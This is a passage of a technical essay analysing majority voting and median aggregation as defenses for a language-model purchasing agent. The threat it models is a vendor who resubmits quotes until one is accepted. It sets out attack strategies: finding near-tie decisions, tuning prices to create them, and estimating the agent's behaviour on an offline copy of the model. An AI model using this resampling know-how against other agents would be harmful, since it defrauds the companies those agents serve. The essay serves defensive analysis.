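A company that relies on its best estimate of p could therefore leave itself badly exposed. If it runs 50 trials and sees five acceptances, its best estimate is p = 0.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. At the upper end of that interval, keeping the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds below 1% takes 61 votes, compared with 23 at p = 0.1.

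Certifying that an answer is the modal one also takes more samples than having it win the vote. Ota and colleagues tested several certification procedures, including on a problem where the modal answer led the runner-up by 22 percentage points. The procedures succeeded in 15% to 38% of trials with up to 64 samples, and in 77% to 94% with up to 256. By the binomial formula, a simple vote of 65 samples with two options and the same lead would pick the modal answer about 97% of the time.

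### More than two possible answers

A purchasing agent may be able to ask for a discount or refer a quote to a manager, as well as accept or reject it. The most common answer then wins the vote even without a majority, so the effect of voting depends on how likely the exploitable choice is compared with the agent's most likely answer.

Let p₁ be the probability of the modal answer and p₂ the probability of a rival. Each vote scores −1 if it goes to the modal answer, +1 if it goes to the rival and 0 otherwise. The rival ties or beats the modal answer only if the total score S is zero or more.

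1. For any number x above 1, x^S is at least 1 whenever S is at least 0. The chance that the rival catches up is therefore no larger than the expected value of x^S.
2. Because the votes are independent, this expected value is the nth power of its value for a single vote, which is p₁/x + p₂x + (1 − p₁ − p₂).
3. The choice x = √(p₁/p₂) makes the expression as small as possible and reduces it to 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)².

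The chance that the rival catches the modal answer is therefore at most

(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)^n.

With two options, p₁ = 1−p and p₂ = p, so the expression becomes (4p(1−p))^(n/2), the bound derived earlier. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, derive this result for any number of answers by adding the bounds for all the rivals. They also prove that, as n grows, the chance that the modal answer loses shrinks exponentially at exactly the rate −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²), where p₂ is the strongest rival's probability. A better proof could therefore improve the bound only by factors that matter less as votes accumulate.

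Feng and colleagues tested a closely related rate, (√p₁ − √p₂)², on real models. They estimated it for each question from 100 samples, then measured how quickly the vote's error fell as they added votes. The estimated and measured rates had correlations of 0.86 to 1.00 across four combinations of open-weight models and benchmarks.

For the defense, the strongest rival may be the wrong one to worry about. Suppose the purchasing agent rejects in 50% of its samples, asks for a discount in 40% and accepts in 10%. The formula gives two very different requirements for 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.01:

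- Making sure that "reject" beats "ask for a discount" every time takes about 2,060 votes, because the two are nearly tied.
- Making sure that "accept" never catches "reject" takes about 70, because 10% is far from 50%.

If the vendor gains nothing from being asked for a discount, only the second requirement matters here. Published bounds on self-consistency count every answer other than the most common one as an error, including answers that don't benefit the vendor, so they can greatly overstate the number of votes needed for protection.

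The agent can do better still by first sorting every sample into "accept" or "do not accept" and voting on that. The split becomes 90% to 10%, and 23 votes are enough. The agent can then choose between rejecting and asking for a discount in a separate vote, where a mistake does little harm.

### How the other answers share their votes

Sorting the answers this way also prevents the vote splitting described earlier, which can let "accept" win even though most samples decline. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) proves that if one invalid answer is more probable than any single valid answer, the chance that a valid answer wins falls exponentially with the number of votes. The two-option formula is therefore safe only if the agent counts all harmless answers as one option.

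Voting can shrink the exploitable probability faster when the exploitable answers differ from one another. A vendor might profit from an order of 100, 200 or 500 units, and an agent that votes on the exact order splits its bad votes three ways. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) makes a similar point about accuracy, noting that a model that only separates right from wrong answers underestimates accuracy when the wrong answers disagree.

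*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) tested the effect of splitting wrong votes among different answers by altering recorded votes. Each vote for the most popular wrong answer was switched to the least popular one with probability one-half. The number of wrong votes stayed the same, but the success rate rose by 1.06 percentage points, close to the predicted 1.03. The reverse change lowered it by 0.07 points. A wrong answer is most likely to win the vote when errors concentrate on it, which a vendor's persuasive pitch may cause.

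### Sample-size bounds based on the margin

Many published results express the number of votes through the *margin*, Δ = p₁ − p₂, the difference in probability between the modal answer and its nearest rival. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove two such results for questions whose correct answer is the modal one:

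- 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² votes are enough to return the correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ.
- With 1/Δ² votes or fewer, there are cases in which voting fails with a probability that does not shrink as the margin does.

The number of votes needed depends on the square of the margin Δ. After n votes, the modal answer leads by nΔ votes on average, while random variation in that lead grows only in proportion to √n. The lead becomes clearly larger than the variation once n exceeds 1/Δ², so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. At p = 0.4, the margin is 0.2 and 1/Δ² is 25, but a vote of 25 samples still returns the exploitable choice 15% of the time.

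To cover k attempts, the company can replace δ with δ/k, which gives 2 ln(k/δ)/Δ² votes. For two options, the earlier formula has −ln(1 − Δ²) in place of Δ². The two formulas give nearly equal results when the margin is small, but they differ noticeably for lopsided decisions. For 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.01, the margin-based formula gives 37 votes at p = 0.1, while the earlier formula gives 23 and the exact calculation gives 19. At p = 0.4, the three figures are 577, 565 and about 445.

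The margin also understates how fast errors fall when the probability is spread over many answers, as Li and Long (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. A lead of 55% to 45% has the same margin, 0.1, as a lead of 20% to 10% with the other 70% scattered over many rare answers. But a 99% chance that the leader stays ahead of the runner-up requires up to 917 votes in the first case and only 267 in the second. Most votes in the second case go to neither answer, so they add no noise to the difference between the top two.

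Voting can shrink the exploitable probability exponentially even though some authors describe the improvement as slow. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the error of self-consistency declines only in proportion to 1/n, but this error measures how accurately the vote share estimates the answer's true probability, p. The variance of that estimate is p(1−p)/n, so eleven votes at p = 0.1 give a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which is too imprecise to estimate p well. But the agent only needs to know whether "accept" has more than half the votes, and one half is more than four standard deviations above p.

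### Prices and other numbers

Some decisions are numbers, such as the price the purchasing agent would pay for an item. Suppose the agent's samples average $100 with a standard deviation of $10, and the vendor asks for a price repeatedly and keeps the highest offer. Voting works poorly here because two samples may rarely name exactly the same price, but the agent can average its samples instead.

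Averaging n independent samples divides the standard deviation by √n. If the offers follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 single-sample offers is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or $125. If each offer is an average of nine samples, the standard deviation falls from $10 to $3.33, and the highest of 100 offers averages about $108. With 100 samples per offer, the highest averages $102.50. The vendor's gain from resampling also shrinks by √n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

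This is much slower than the exponential fall for yes-or-no decisions, because the vendor profits from every extra dollar. If the vendor can profit only above a fixed price, the decline is fast again. A single sample exceeds $120 about 2.3% of the time, since $120 is two standard deviations above the mean. For an average of nine samples, $120 is six standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion.

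These figures assume that the samples do not share errors. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that appears in every sample, and samples from one model are often similar. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) calculates that ten runs with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

They also assume that extreme values are rare, which is not always true of language models. *OmniPred* (2024), which trained a language model to predict numerical results, reports that the model sometimes produced extreme outliers, usually by getting an exponent or a leading digit wrong. One such value can badly distort an average. Suppose the purchasing agent normally offers $100 but misplaces the decimal point in 1% of its samples and offers $1,000. With eleven samples, at least one error occurs 10.5% of the time, and a single error raises the average to $182. Averaging makes bad offers smaller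 but about ten times as frequent, and the vendor has a better than even chance of getting one within seven attempts.

The *median*, the middle value when the samples are put in order, avoids this problem. It can reach $1,000 only if at least six of the eleven samples do, so the binomial formula with p = 0.01 gives a chance of about 4 in 10 billion. The median is in effect a majority vote on whether the price should be above any given level, so the chance that rare, extreme errors distort it also falls exponentially with the number of samples. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) uses medians of repeated samples for similar reasons, and one term in its bound on the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

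The median's advantage over the mean depends on the outliers. On OmniPred's harder set of tasks, the median of the samples had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the mean. On a set the model had learned almost perfectly, both had an error of 0.01. Human forecasts show a similar contrast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares the two methods using the Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts. For a survey of the general public, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586. For expert forecasters, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123.

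The mean is better when extreme samples are rare. For bell-shaped noise and many samples, the median's standard deviation is about 25% larger than the mean's, so the vendor's best offer would be slightly higher with the median. The choice also depends on how errors are penalized. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) explains that the mean is the right summary when the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median when it grows in proportion to the error. For an agent whose offers a resampler can collect, the median is usually safer, because the resampler keeps the extreme values that the median ignores.

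However, combining samples does not make the typical answer more accurate. In *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) repeatedly asked a language model for the nutrient content of foods. Taking medians alone left a typical error of 31.9%. Adding consistency checks and web evidence reduced it to 10.1%.

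## What if the exploiter can choose among many decisions?

So far, the vendor has had one quote and one value of p. A real vendor can offer hundreds of products at different prices, some harder for the purchasing agent to judge than others. Although the fall is exponential on single decisions, an average that includes near-ties usually falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

### Why the average falls as 1/√n

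Let f be the density of p across decisions, so that the share of decisions with p in any short interval is f times the interval's length. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, f is 2 throughout that range. The contribution of decisions with p just below one half follows in three steps.

1. Take a decision with p = 1/2 − t, where t is small. Among n votes, the number of acceptances averages n/2 − nt, with a standard deviation of about √n/2.
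2. "Accept" wins if the count exceeds its average by at least nt, which is 2t√n standard deviations. For large n the count roughly follows a bell curve, so q is the area of the curve beyond that point.
3. Adding up q over all values of t gives 1/√(2π), or 0.399, divided by the scale factor 2√n. Multiplying by the density at one half gives an average voted probability of about 0.2 f(1/2)/√n.

The table provides a check on this result for p spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The second column is calculated by integrating the exact binomial formula, and the last column shows a single decision with the same average p.

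| Votes (n) | Average q, p spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 | Approximation, 0.4/√n | q for one decision with p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| 11 | 11.3% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| 101 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0.000003% |
| 401 | 2.0% | 2.0% | practically 0% |

Increasing the votes from 101 to 401 only halves the average success rate of attacks. With 101 votes, a company that estimated its protection from the average p of 25% would expect almost no attacks to succeed, but about one attempt in 25 on a randomly chosen decision would.

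*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) proves a bound with the same exponent. If the density never exceeds B, the average after n votes differs from its limit by at most about 1.25B/√n, plus a term that shrinks exponentially in n. The constant is about six times the one derived above because the bound covers decisions on both sides of one half and overestimates the error on each side.

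The decline is slow only if some decisions have p near one half. If p never exceeded 0.4, Liu's result would bound the error by e^(−0.02n), and the decline would be exponential again. The flip rates reported earlier make such a limit on p seem unlikely, since about a tenth of Yagubyan's combinations of judge and question had flip rates above 40%. That implies a density of roughly 1 near one half, which would add about 2 percentage points to the average error at 101 votes.

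### What an average can hide

When an agent is tested on many bad quotes, its average acceptance rate can stop changing as votes are added while many decisions are still exploitable. Voting lowers q on decisions where it starts just below one half and raises it on decisions where it starts just above, and the two changes cancel in the average. A company that plots the average against the number of votes and stops adding votes when the curve goes flat may therefore stop too early.

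If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cancellation is complete, so the average stays at 50% for every odd number of votes. But the contribution to that average from decisions with p below one half falls from 12.5 percentage points with one vote to 2.0 with 101.

*Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles* (Lopes, 2013) found the same cancellation in machine-learning systems that combine many classifiers by majority vote. The average error approaches its limit at the rate 1/n, with a constant that depends on the slope of the density at one half. Lopes also cites an earlier informal derivation in which the probability that a finite vote disagrees with an unlimited one falls only as 1/√n. The 1/√n rate is the relevant one for the defense because a vendor exploits individual decisions and gains nothing from the average.

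Voting can also have very different effects on populations with the same average p. In one of Liu's examples, about half the decisions have p = 0.49 and the rest have p = 0, which gives an average of 25%, as in the table. Voting would eventually bring this average to zero, but Liu's bound shows that the first 101 votes lower it by less than five percentage points.

Liu proves that if a company repeats each decision J times, the results determine the average under voting for every odd vote count up to J. For larger vote counts, two populations of decisions can produce identical test results but have different averages, however many decisions the company tests. Fifty trials per decision can therefore show how well 49 votes would work, but predicting how well 101 would work requires an assumption about how p is distributed.

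### The near-tie band

The 1/√n result applies to a vendor who makes one attempt on a random decision. A vendor who can repeat each request k times can exploit any decision where q is about 1/k or more, since success then takes k or fewer attempts on average.

The earlier per-decision bound, (4p(1−p))^(n/2), shows where these decisions lie. Substituting p = 1/2 − t turns it into (1 − 4t²)^(n/2), which is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to 1/k and solving for t gives

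t = √(ln k / 2n).

The exploiter needs more than k attempts on average for decisions that are more than this distance below one half. Decisions closer to one half form a *near-tie band*, where n votes may not be enough. For k = 1,000, the band is 0.185 wide with 101 votes and 0.093 wide with 401. Halving the width therefore takes four times as many votes.

The formula somewhat overstates the width because it comes from an upper bound. In an exact binomial calculation, q reaches 1/1,000 at p = 0.35 with 101 votes and at about p = 0.423 with 401, so the true widths are 0.15 and 0.077. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, 30% of decisions lie in the band with 101 votes and 15% with 401. Reducing that share to 3% would take about 10,000 votes per decision.

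The vendor also gets little from extra attempts. Going from 1,000 attempts to a million widens the band by a factor of √2, from 0.185 to 0.26 at 101 votes, and the company can cancel the change by doubling its votes. It is the supply of near-ties, more than the vendor's patience, that makes this attack hard to stop. (A shared random threshold, an alternative to voting, treats near-ties differently.)

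### The same law in benchmark results

Feng and colleagues show that the average error of self-consistency over a dataset falls as 1/√n if the density of m near zero is proportional to 1/√m, where m = (√p₁ − √p₂)² is the rate given earlier. They assume infinitely many questions on which the modal answer is correct, and model the error on each as e^(−mn).

With two options, this condition amounts to p having a smooth density at one half. For p = 1/2 − t, m is approximately 2t², so if t is spread evenly, the density of m is proportional to 1/√m. The resulting average is 0.63 f(1/2)/√n. This is about three times the value derived above, because the model uses an upper bound on the error in place of the error itself, but the exponent of n is the same.

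The exponent is often one half, but not always. Feng and colleagues get one half when the top two probabilities are spread uniformly over their possible values, and also when questions where both are low get less weight. In a third family, they weight each question by m^r, which suppresses near-ties and makes the error fall faster, as n^(−r−1/2). A lemma in their appendix gives the unweighted density for this family too, but its proof and the main text support the faster rate. Liu's more general theorem is consistent with these results. If the share of decisions within t of one half shrinks like t^κ, the gap to the limit shrinks at least as fast as n^(−κ/2), and no better exponent holds for all such populations.

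To test the law, Feng and colleagues drew 100 answers to each question, treated these as the model's true distribution, and simulated votes by sampling from them. They plotted results for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and for Qwen2.5-32B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at temperatures from 0.4 to 1. They report very strong power-law scaling on questions where the model's most common answer was correct, and weaker scaling where it was wrong. With all questions combined, error on the free-response benchmarks followed a power law, while error on the multiple-choice benchmarks often rose and fell as they added votes.

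An accept-or-reject decision resembles a multiple-choice question, so a company should not expect a smooth curve from its full set of decisions. The results for questions whose most common answer is correct are the closer match to decisions that voting can protect. Even for these questions, 100 answers are too few to identify the closest ties. When two answers are equally likely, the measured gap between them has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so a true tie can easily appear as 55 to 45.

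The same paper shows that minimizing average error can be a poor defense against a resampler. If the margins are known in advance, giving each question its own number of samples reduces the average error from 1/√n to about 1/n, where n is now the average number of samples per question. But the optimal plan gives no samples to questions with margins below a cutoff, because each sample reduces the error more elsewhere. In an agent under attack, those questions would be the near-ties that a vendor is looking for.

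### Decisions with a very small p

The other end of the distribution contains decisions that the agent almost always gets right. Suppose a vendor makes k attempts on every decision in a large population. If each attempt on a given decision succeeds with probability p, the chance that the decision remains unexploited is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But the unexploited share of the whole population can fall much more slowly, because some decisions have such a small p that they remain unexploited after a very large number of attempts.

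Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the exact condition. If the density of p near zero is Cp^(b−1), then for large k the surviving share is

∫ (1−p)^k C p^(b−1) dp ≈ C ∫ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in k implies a density of this form. An even spread of p down to zero has b = 1, and the surviving share then falls as 1/k. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds that if the density vanishes fast enough near zero, the share falls faster than any power of k.

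Voting changes the exponent. Write m = (n+1)/2 for the smallest majority.

1. For small p, the voted probability is approximately q = C(n, m) p^m.
2. The share of decisions with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b.
3. Since q is below y when p is below (y/C(n, m))^(1/m), the share of decisions with q below y is proportional to y^(b/m).
4. The surviving share therefore falls as k^(−b/m), so voting changes the exponent from b to 2b/(n+1).

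In this example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so b = 1. The table gives the share of decisions that a vendor has still not exploited after k attempts on each.

| Votes (n) | Exponent | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| 5 | 1/3 | 47% | 21% | 2.1% |
| 11 | 1/6 | 86% | 58% | 17% |

Without voting, ten times as many attempts leave one tenth as many survivors. With five votes they leave about 46% as many, and with eleven about 68%. Here the slow power-law decline favors the company, because its safest decisions survive much longer. This result applies once k is large enough that most survivors have small p. Voting does not protect near-ties, which the vendor exploits early.

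Measuring b for a real agent is difficult because the decisions that determine it rarely produce even one acceptance in testing. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a distribution that must also match the number of items with no successes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues did not try to extrapolate beyond the number of trials they had. A company that has tested each decision 50 times should be similarly cautious about predicting survival over a million attempts.

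### What the vendor must know, and what the search costs

A vendor who wants one sale does not need to know which decisions are near-ties. Suppose a new quote is no harder to submit than a repeat. Each rejection is evidence that the quote has a low q, so the vendor should try a different one next. The expected number of attempts is then 1 divided by the average q. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the vendor needs about 25 attempts against 101 votes and 50 against 401. A vendor who could only repeat a quote with p = 0.25 would need about 30 million attempts against 101 votes.

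For a general density f, the vendor needs about 5√n/f(1/2) attempts. Because this number grows as √n, the purchasing agent must draw 100 times as many samples per decision to make the vendor try ten times as often. This is far less favorable to the agent than the single-decision case, where it needed only 4.5 extra votes to offset ten times as many attempts.

Finding a weak decision that can be exploited repeatedly takes more work, because one acceptance could be luck. Statisticians have studied the same problem with a bag of coins in which a share α are "heavy", with a higher chance of heads than the rest. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (2012) gives a strategy that identifies a heavy coin in at most

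(16/ε²) × ((1−α)/α + L)

tosses on average, where 2ε is the difference between the two chances of heads and L grows only with the logarithms of 1/α and of the certainty required. When heavy coins are rare, halving their share roughly doubles the bound. Quadrupling the votes halves the near-tie band, so it also roughly doubles this part of the vendor's cost.

Voting partly offsets that increase by making near-ties easier to recognize. With a single sample, the agent's acceptance rates for decisions with p = 0.48 and p = 0.3 differ by 18 percentage points. With 101 votes, the agent accepts the first 34% of the time and the second about 0.001% of the time, so the difference is nearly twice as large. The number of tosses needed to tell the two decisions apart is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that difference.

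Keeping the vote count secret would not help much. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* assumes that the searcher knows α and both chances of heads. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (2016) compares upper bounds on the number of flips for searchers who know less. For a searcher who knows none of the three values, the bound grows only by logarithmic factors and is otherwise still proportional to 1/α and to the inverse square of the difference between the two chances of heads.

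A vendor with access to the same model could search without contacting the company. Running 100 single, unvoted samples on its own copy would let it estimate p to within about 10 percentage points, close enough to identify good candidates. To do this, the vendor would need the agent's prompt and any private information the agent consults, such as old invoices, because both can change p.

The vendor can also create near-ties by adjusting the price. Suppose the agent accepts an item at $100 in half of its samples, and each extra dollar lowers that share, p, by two percentage points. If the agent decides from a single sample, a vendor with 1,000 attempts can expect to sell the item for almost $125, where p is 0.001. Majority voting lowers that price to $107.50 with 101 votes and about $103.85 with 401. Near-ties remain exploitable at any vote count, but when p depends smoothly on price, each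 one costs the company only a few dollars.

Other near-ties can be much more expensive. An agent may be undecided about whether an invoice is genuine because the evidence is thin. A vendor who finds such a case can raise the invoice amount without making the decision any clearer.

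## What if the votes in a run share the same error?

Suppose all eleven votes in a run accept the overpriced quote. The model may have a stable preference for accepting it (covered in the next section), so that most samples accept in every run. Then p is high, but the votes are still independent and the binomial formula still applies. Alternatively, a problem in this run alone may have affected all eleven votes, such as a search that returned an outdated price list. Only this kind of *shared shock*, which changes p from one run to the next, breaks the independence assumed so far.

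### Where shared shocks come from

Plain self-consistency leaves little room for random errors shared across a run's votes, because a slip in one chain does not affect the others. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) report near-zero dependence between attempts at the same problem in the sampling logs they studied.

Agents, however, often do part of the work once and share the result among the votes:

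- **One plan.** The agent samples a plan and then branches into several votes. Bay and Yearick note that attempts with a long shared opening are more alike than attempts that branch early. Some extensions of Condorcet's jury theorem, which Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, reviews, include an opinion leader who sways the other voters. A shared plan has a similar effect.
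- **One document.** The agent searches for market prices once, and every vote relies on what it finds.
- **One model version or server state.** The provider may update the model between runs, or its servers may be under a different load.

Extra sampling can leave such shared errors unchanged, as Cai, Wang and colleagues point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026).

### A floor that more votes cannot remove

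Let r be the chance that one vote accepts the quote in a particular run. Each run draws a new r, and the average of r over all runs is p. Once r is drawn, the votes in that run are independent.

As before, adding votes drives the chance that "accept" wins toward zero if r is below one half and toward one if r is above it. So as n grows, q approaches the share of runs in which r is above one half.

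Suppose the search returns the outdated price list in 5% of runs, and 90% of the votes in those runs accept, compared with 5.8% in the other runs. The average p is still 10%, but as the agent draws more votes, q now settles at 5% instead of zero. The vendor then needs 20 attempts on average, however many more votes the agent draws. Aksu derives a similar floor for solvers that share a cause of error.

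### A worked example

Shared shocks usually vary in strength, so r can take many values. The beta distribution, whose density is proportional to r^(α−1) (1−r)^(β−1), is a common model for a varying probability. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to calculate the accuracy of votes that are not independent.

The *within-run correlation*, ρ, measures how closely two votes in the same run move together. It equals the variance of r divided by p(1−p). For example, when p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, if one vote accepts, the chance that another vote in the same run also accepts is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 28%, instead of 10%.

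1. For a beta distribution, ρ = 1/(α+β+1), so α + β = (1−0.2)/0.2 = 4.
2. The mean is α/(α+β), so α = 0.4 and β = 3.6. As a check, the variance is 0.4 × 3.6/(4² × 5) = 0.018, and 0.018/0.09 = 0.2.
3. The floor is the area of the density above one half. The integral of r^(−0.6) (1−r)^2.6 is 0.0311 from 0.5 to 1 and 1.3742 from 0 to 1, and 0.0311/1.3742 = 0.0227.

The floor is therefore about 2.3%, even though r is below about 4% in half of the runs. The table compares this agent with one whose votes are independent. Its values come from the beta-binomial formula, which averages the binomial formula over r.

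| Votes (n) | q, independent votes | q, correlation 0.2 | Vendor succeeds within 100 attempts, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 99.997% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.2% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 4.8% | 99.3% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 3.5% | 97% |
| 101 | practically 0% | 2.4% | 91% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.3% | 90% |

If the votes in a run share the same error, the vendor needs 28 attempts on average to beat eleven votes, compared with about 3,400 if the votes are independent. Adding more votes can't raise that average above 44.

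The floor rises steeply with the correlation. With p = 0.1, the floor is 0.006% at a correlation of 0.05, so the vendor would need about 18,000 attempts. At a correlation of 0.1, the floor is 0.29% and the vendor would need about 340 attempts. At 0.5, the floor is 7.7% and the vendor would need about 13.

### Why the effective number of votes is only a rough guide

Survey statisticians have long adjusted for correlated answers, for example from members of the same household. Their formula, due to Leslie Kish, converts n correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

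n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.2 no number of votes is worth more than five independent ones. Bay and Yearick show that the formula is exact for the share of votes that an answer receives. It describes how precisely a run estimates p, but the result of a majority vote depends on how often r crosses one half.

In the beta example, the formula underestimates the floor on q. Five independent votes would give q = 0.86%, but the true floor is 2.3%. The formula can also overestimate the floor. Suppose r is 0.28 in 36% of runs and zero in the rest. The mean is again 0.1 and the correlation 0.2, but r never exceeds one half, so q falls to zero as the number of votes grows.

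If r is instead just above one half in 10% of runs and about 0.055 in the others, the mean and correlation are again about the same, but the floor is 10%, so voting gives the company no lasting protection. So a company that knows only p and ρ cannot tell whether the floor is zero or as high as its single-sample error rate.

The company can measure the floor more directly by repeating complete runs and counting how often "accept" wins. In 200 runs of eleven votes, the purchasing agent would accept the quote about seven times on average in the beta example, but almost never if the votes were independent. Rare shocks take more runs to find, and the company would need about 3,000 runs without an acceptance to be 95% confident that q is below 0.1%.

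### Do real votes share shocks?

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether stable preferences alone can explain why a model's samples agree on a wrong answer. They used the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

The analysis measured the winning answer's share of the votes in each run where that answer was wrong. Other runs of the same question were used to estimate the model's accuracy and its preferences among wrong answers. The analysis then simulated independent votes from these estimates and kept the simulated runs that also had a wrong winner. The average winning share in the simulations, divided by the average in the real runs, shows how much of the agreement fixed preferences can reproduce. At 100%, fixed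 preferences reproduce all of it, so shared shocks are not needed to explain the agreement.

| Models | Votes per run | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano | 50 | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models | 32 | 100–101% | 101–106% |

The open-weight models behaved almost exactly as if each vote were an independent draw from a fixed preference. Zhang and colleagues traced the values above 100% to a small bias from estimating preferences with only a few runs. The bias disappeared when they simulated data with known preferences and used those instead of estimates.

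This is encouraging for a purchasing agent that samples every vote separately from one fixed prompt, but it does not rule out rare shocks. A shock that affected one run in 200 would barely change an average over hundreds of runs, yet it could keep the error rate from falling below 0.5%.

For the GPT-4.1 models, the votes in wrong runs agreed more than fixed preferences among wrong answers would produce. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a model in which each run draws its own preferences. On AIME, this model produced 138% to 210% of the observed agreement. Variation between runs is more than large enough to explain the gap, but this model overestimates agreement, so it does not fit the data closely or identify the cause.

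### When the winner changes

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of 50-sample runs in which GPT-4.1-mini answered the same question under two sampling conditions. The winning answer differed in 40% of the 178 GPQA pairs and 82% of the 175 AIME pairs. The table groups the pairs by how strongly the votes agreed in one of the two runs.

| Benchmark | Winner's share of votes in one run | Pairs | Different winner in the other run |
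|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Below 72% | 58 | 64% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72% to below 98% | 50 | 44% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 98% or more | 70 | 17% |
| AIME | Below 28% | 54 | 91% |
| AIME | 28% to below 84% | 61 | 79% |
| AIME | 84% or more | 60 | 78% |

Near-ties can explain many of these changes, especially on AIME, where the model can spread its votes over many answers. If ten answers were equally likely, two runs with independent votes would have different winners 90% of the time. The 91% rate in the group with the least agreement could therefore occur without any shared error.

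Near-ties don't explain well why the winner changed when the votes agreed strongly. If an answer's true probability is 72%, the chance that it would fail to win a majority in a second run of 50 independent votes is less than 0.1%. Even at 60%, the chance is only about 10%. Yet the winner changed in about 34 of the 120 GPQA pairs where it had received at least 72% of the votes, and these make up nearly half of all the GPQA changes. On AIME, about a third of the changes were in pairs where the winner had received at least 84%.

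Something other than random sampling probably changed between those runs. It was most likely the prompt, because the GPT-4.1 data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course who each wrote their own prompt. Ding (2026), who collected these data in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, did not record which exact model versions the participants used. Ding also reports that confident AIME errors were often unparseable, so some apparent changes in the winning answer may be failures to extract it.

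A further experiment by Ding shows how much the order of the answer options can affect the majority's choice. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 answered 48 GPQA questions 50 times each with the options in the original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1-mini's majority chose the same option in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%.

The 40% and 82% figures are therefore not estimates for a company that uses one fixed prompt. The results also do not show that GPT-4.1 is more prone to shared shocks than open-weight models. All the GPT-4.1 data came from the course participants, while Zhang and colleagues sampled all the open-weight models with one prompt and a temperature of 0.7. The difference could come from the models, the sampling procedure or both. Running GPT-4.1 repeatedly under a fixed prompt would help to separate these explanations.

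### Separate contexts and varied prompts

The most direct remedy is for the agent to make a separate plan and run a separate search for each vote. Each vote then has its own r, so it accepts with the average probability p, independently of the others. In the beta example with eleven votes, this reduces q from 3.5% to 0.03%, but the agent must make eleven plans and run eleven searches instead of one of each.

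Separate contexts do not help if every search returns the same outdated price list, or if the provider has switched to a worse model version for the day. The vendor's attempts then also stop being independent. If the agent accepts one overpriced quote, the vendor could infer that it is in a bad state and quickly submit more.

Varying the prompt can also help if the prompt changes between votes and not only between runs. Suppose the agent accepts in 60% of samples when the prompt lists "accept" first, and in 2% when it lists it last. If the agent picks one random order for the whole run, "accept" is the majority preference in half of the runs, so the floor is 50%. If it picks a new random order for each vote, every vote has p = 0.31, and 101 votes bring q below 0.1%.

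The measured gains from diversifying votes are more modest. One variant of the method in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* reduced the correlation between answers to TriviaQA's trivia questions by 20.3% relative to plain self-consistency. A similar reduction in the beta example, from 0.2 to 0.16, would lower the floor from 2.3% to about 1.3%. This is only an illustration, because a correlation measured across many questions also reflects stable differences in difficulty between them.

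### Votes from different models

A panel of models from different providers protects against a bad update or server fault at one provider. It could also outvote one model's stable preference for a bad answer, but only if the other models do not share that preference.

Models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the best model from each provider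 may yield less diversity than it appears to.

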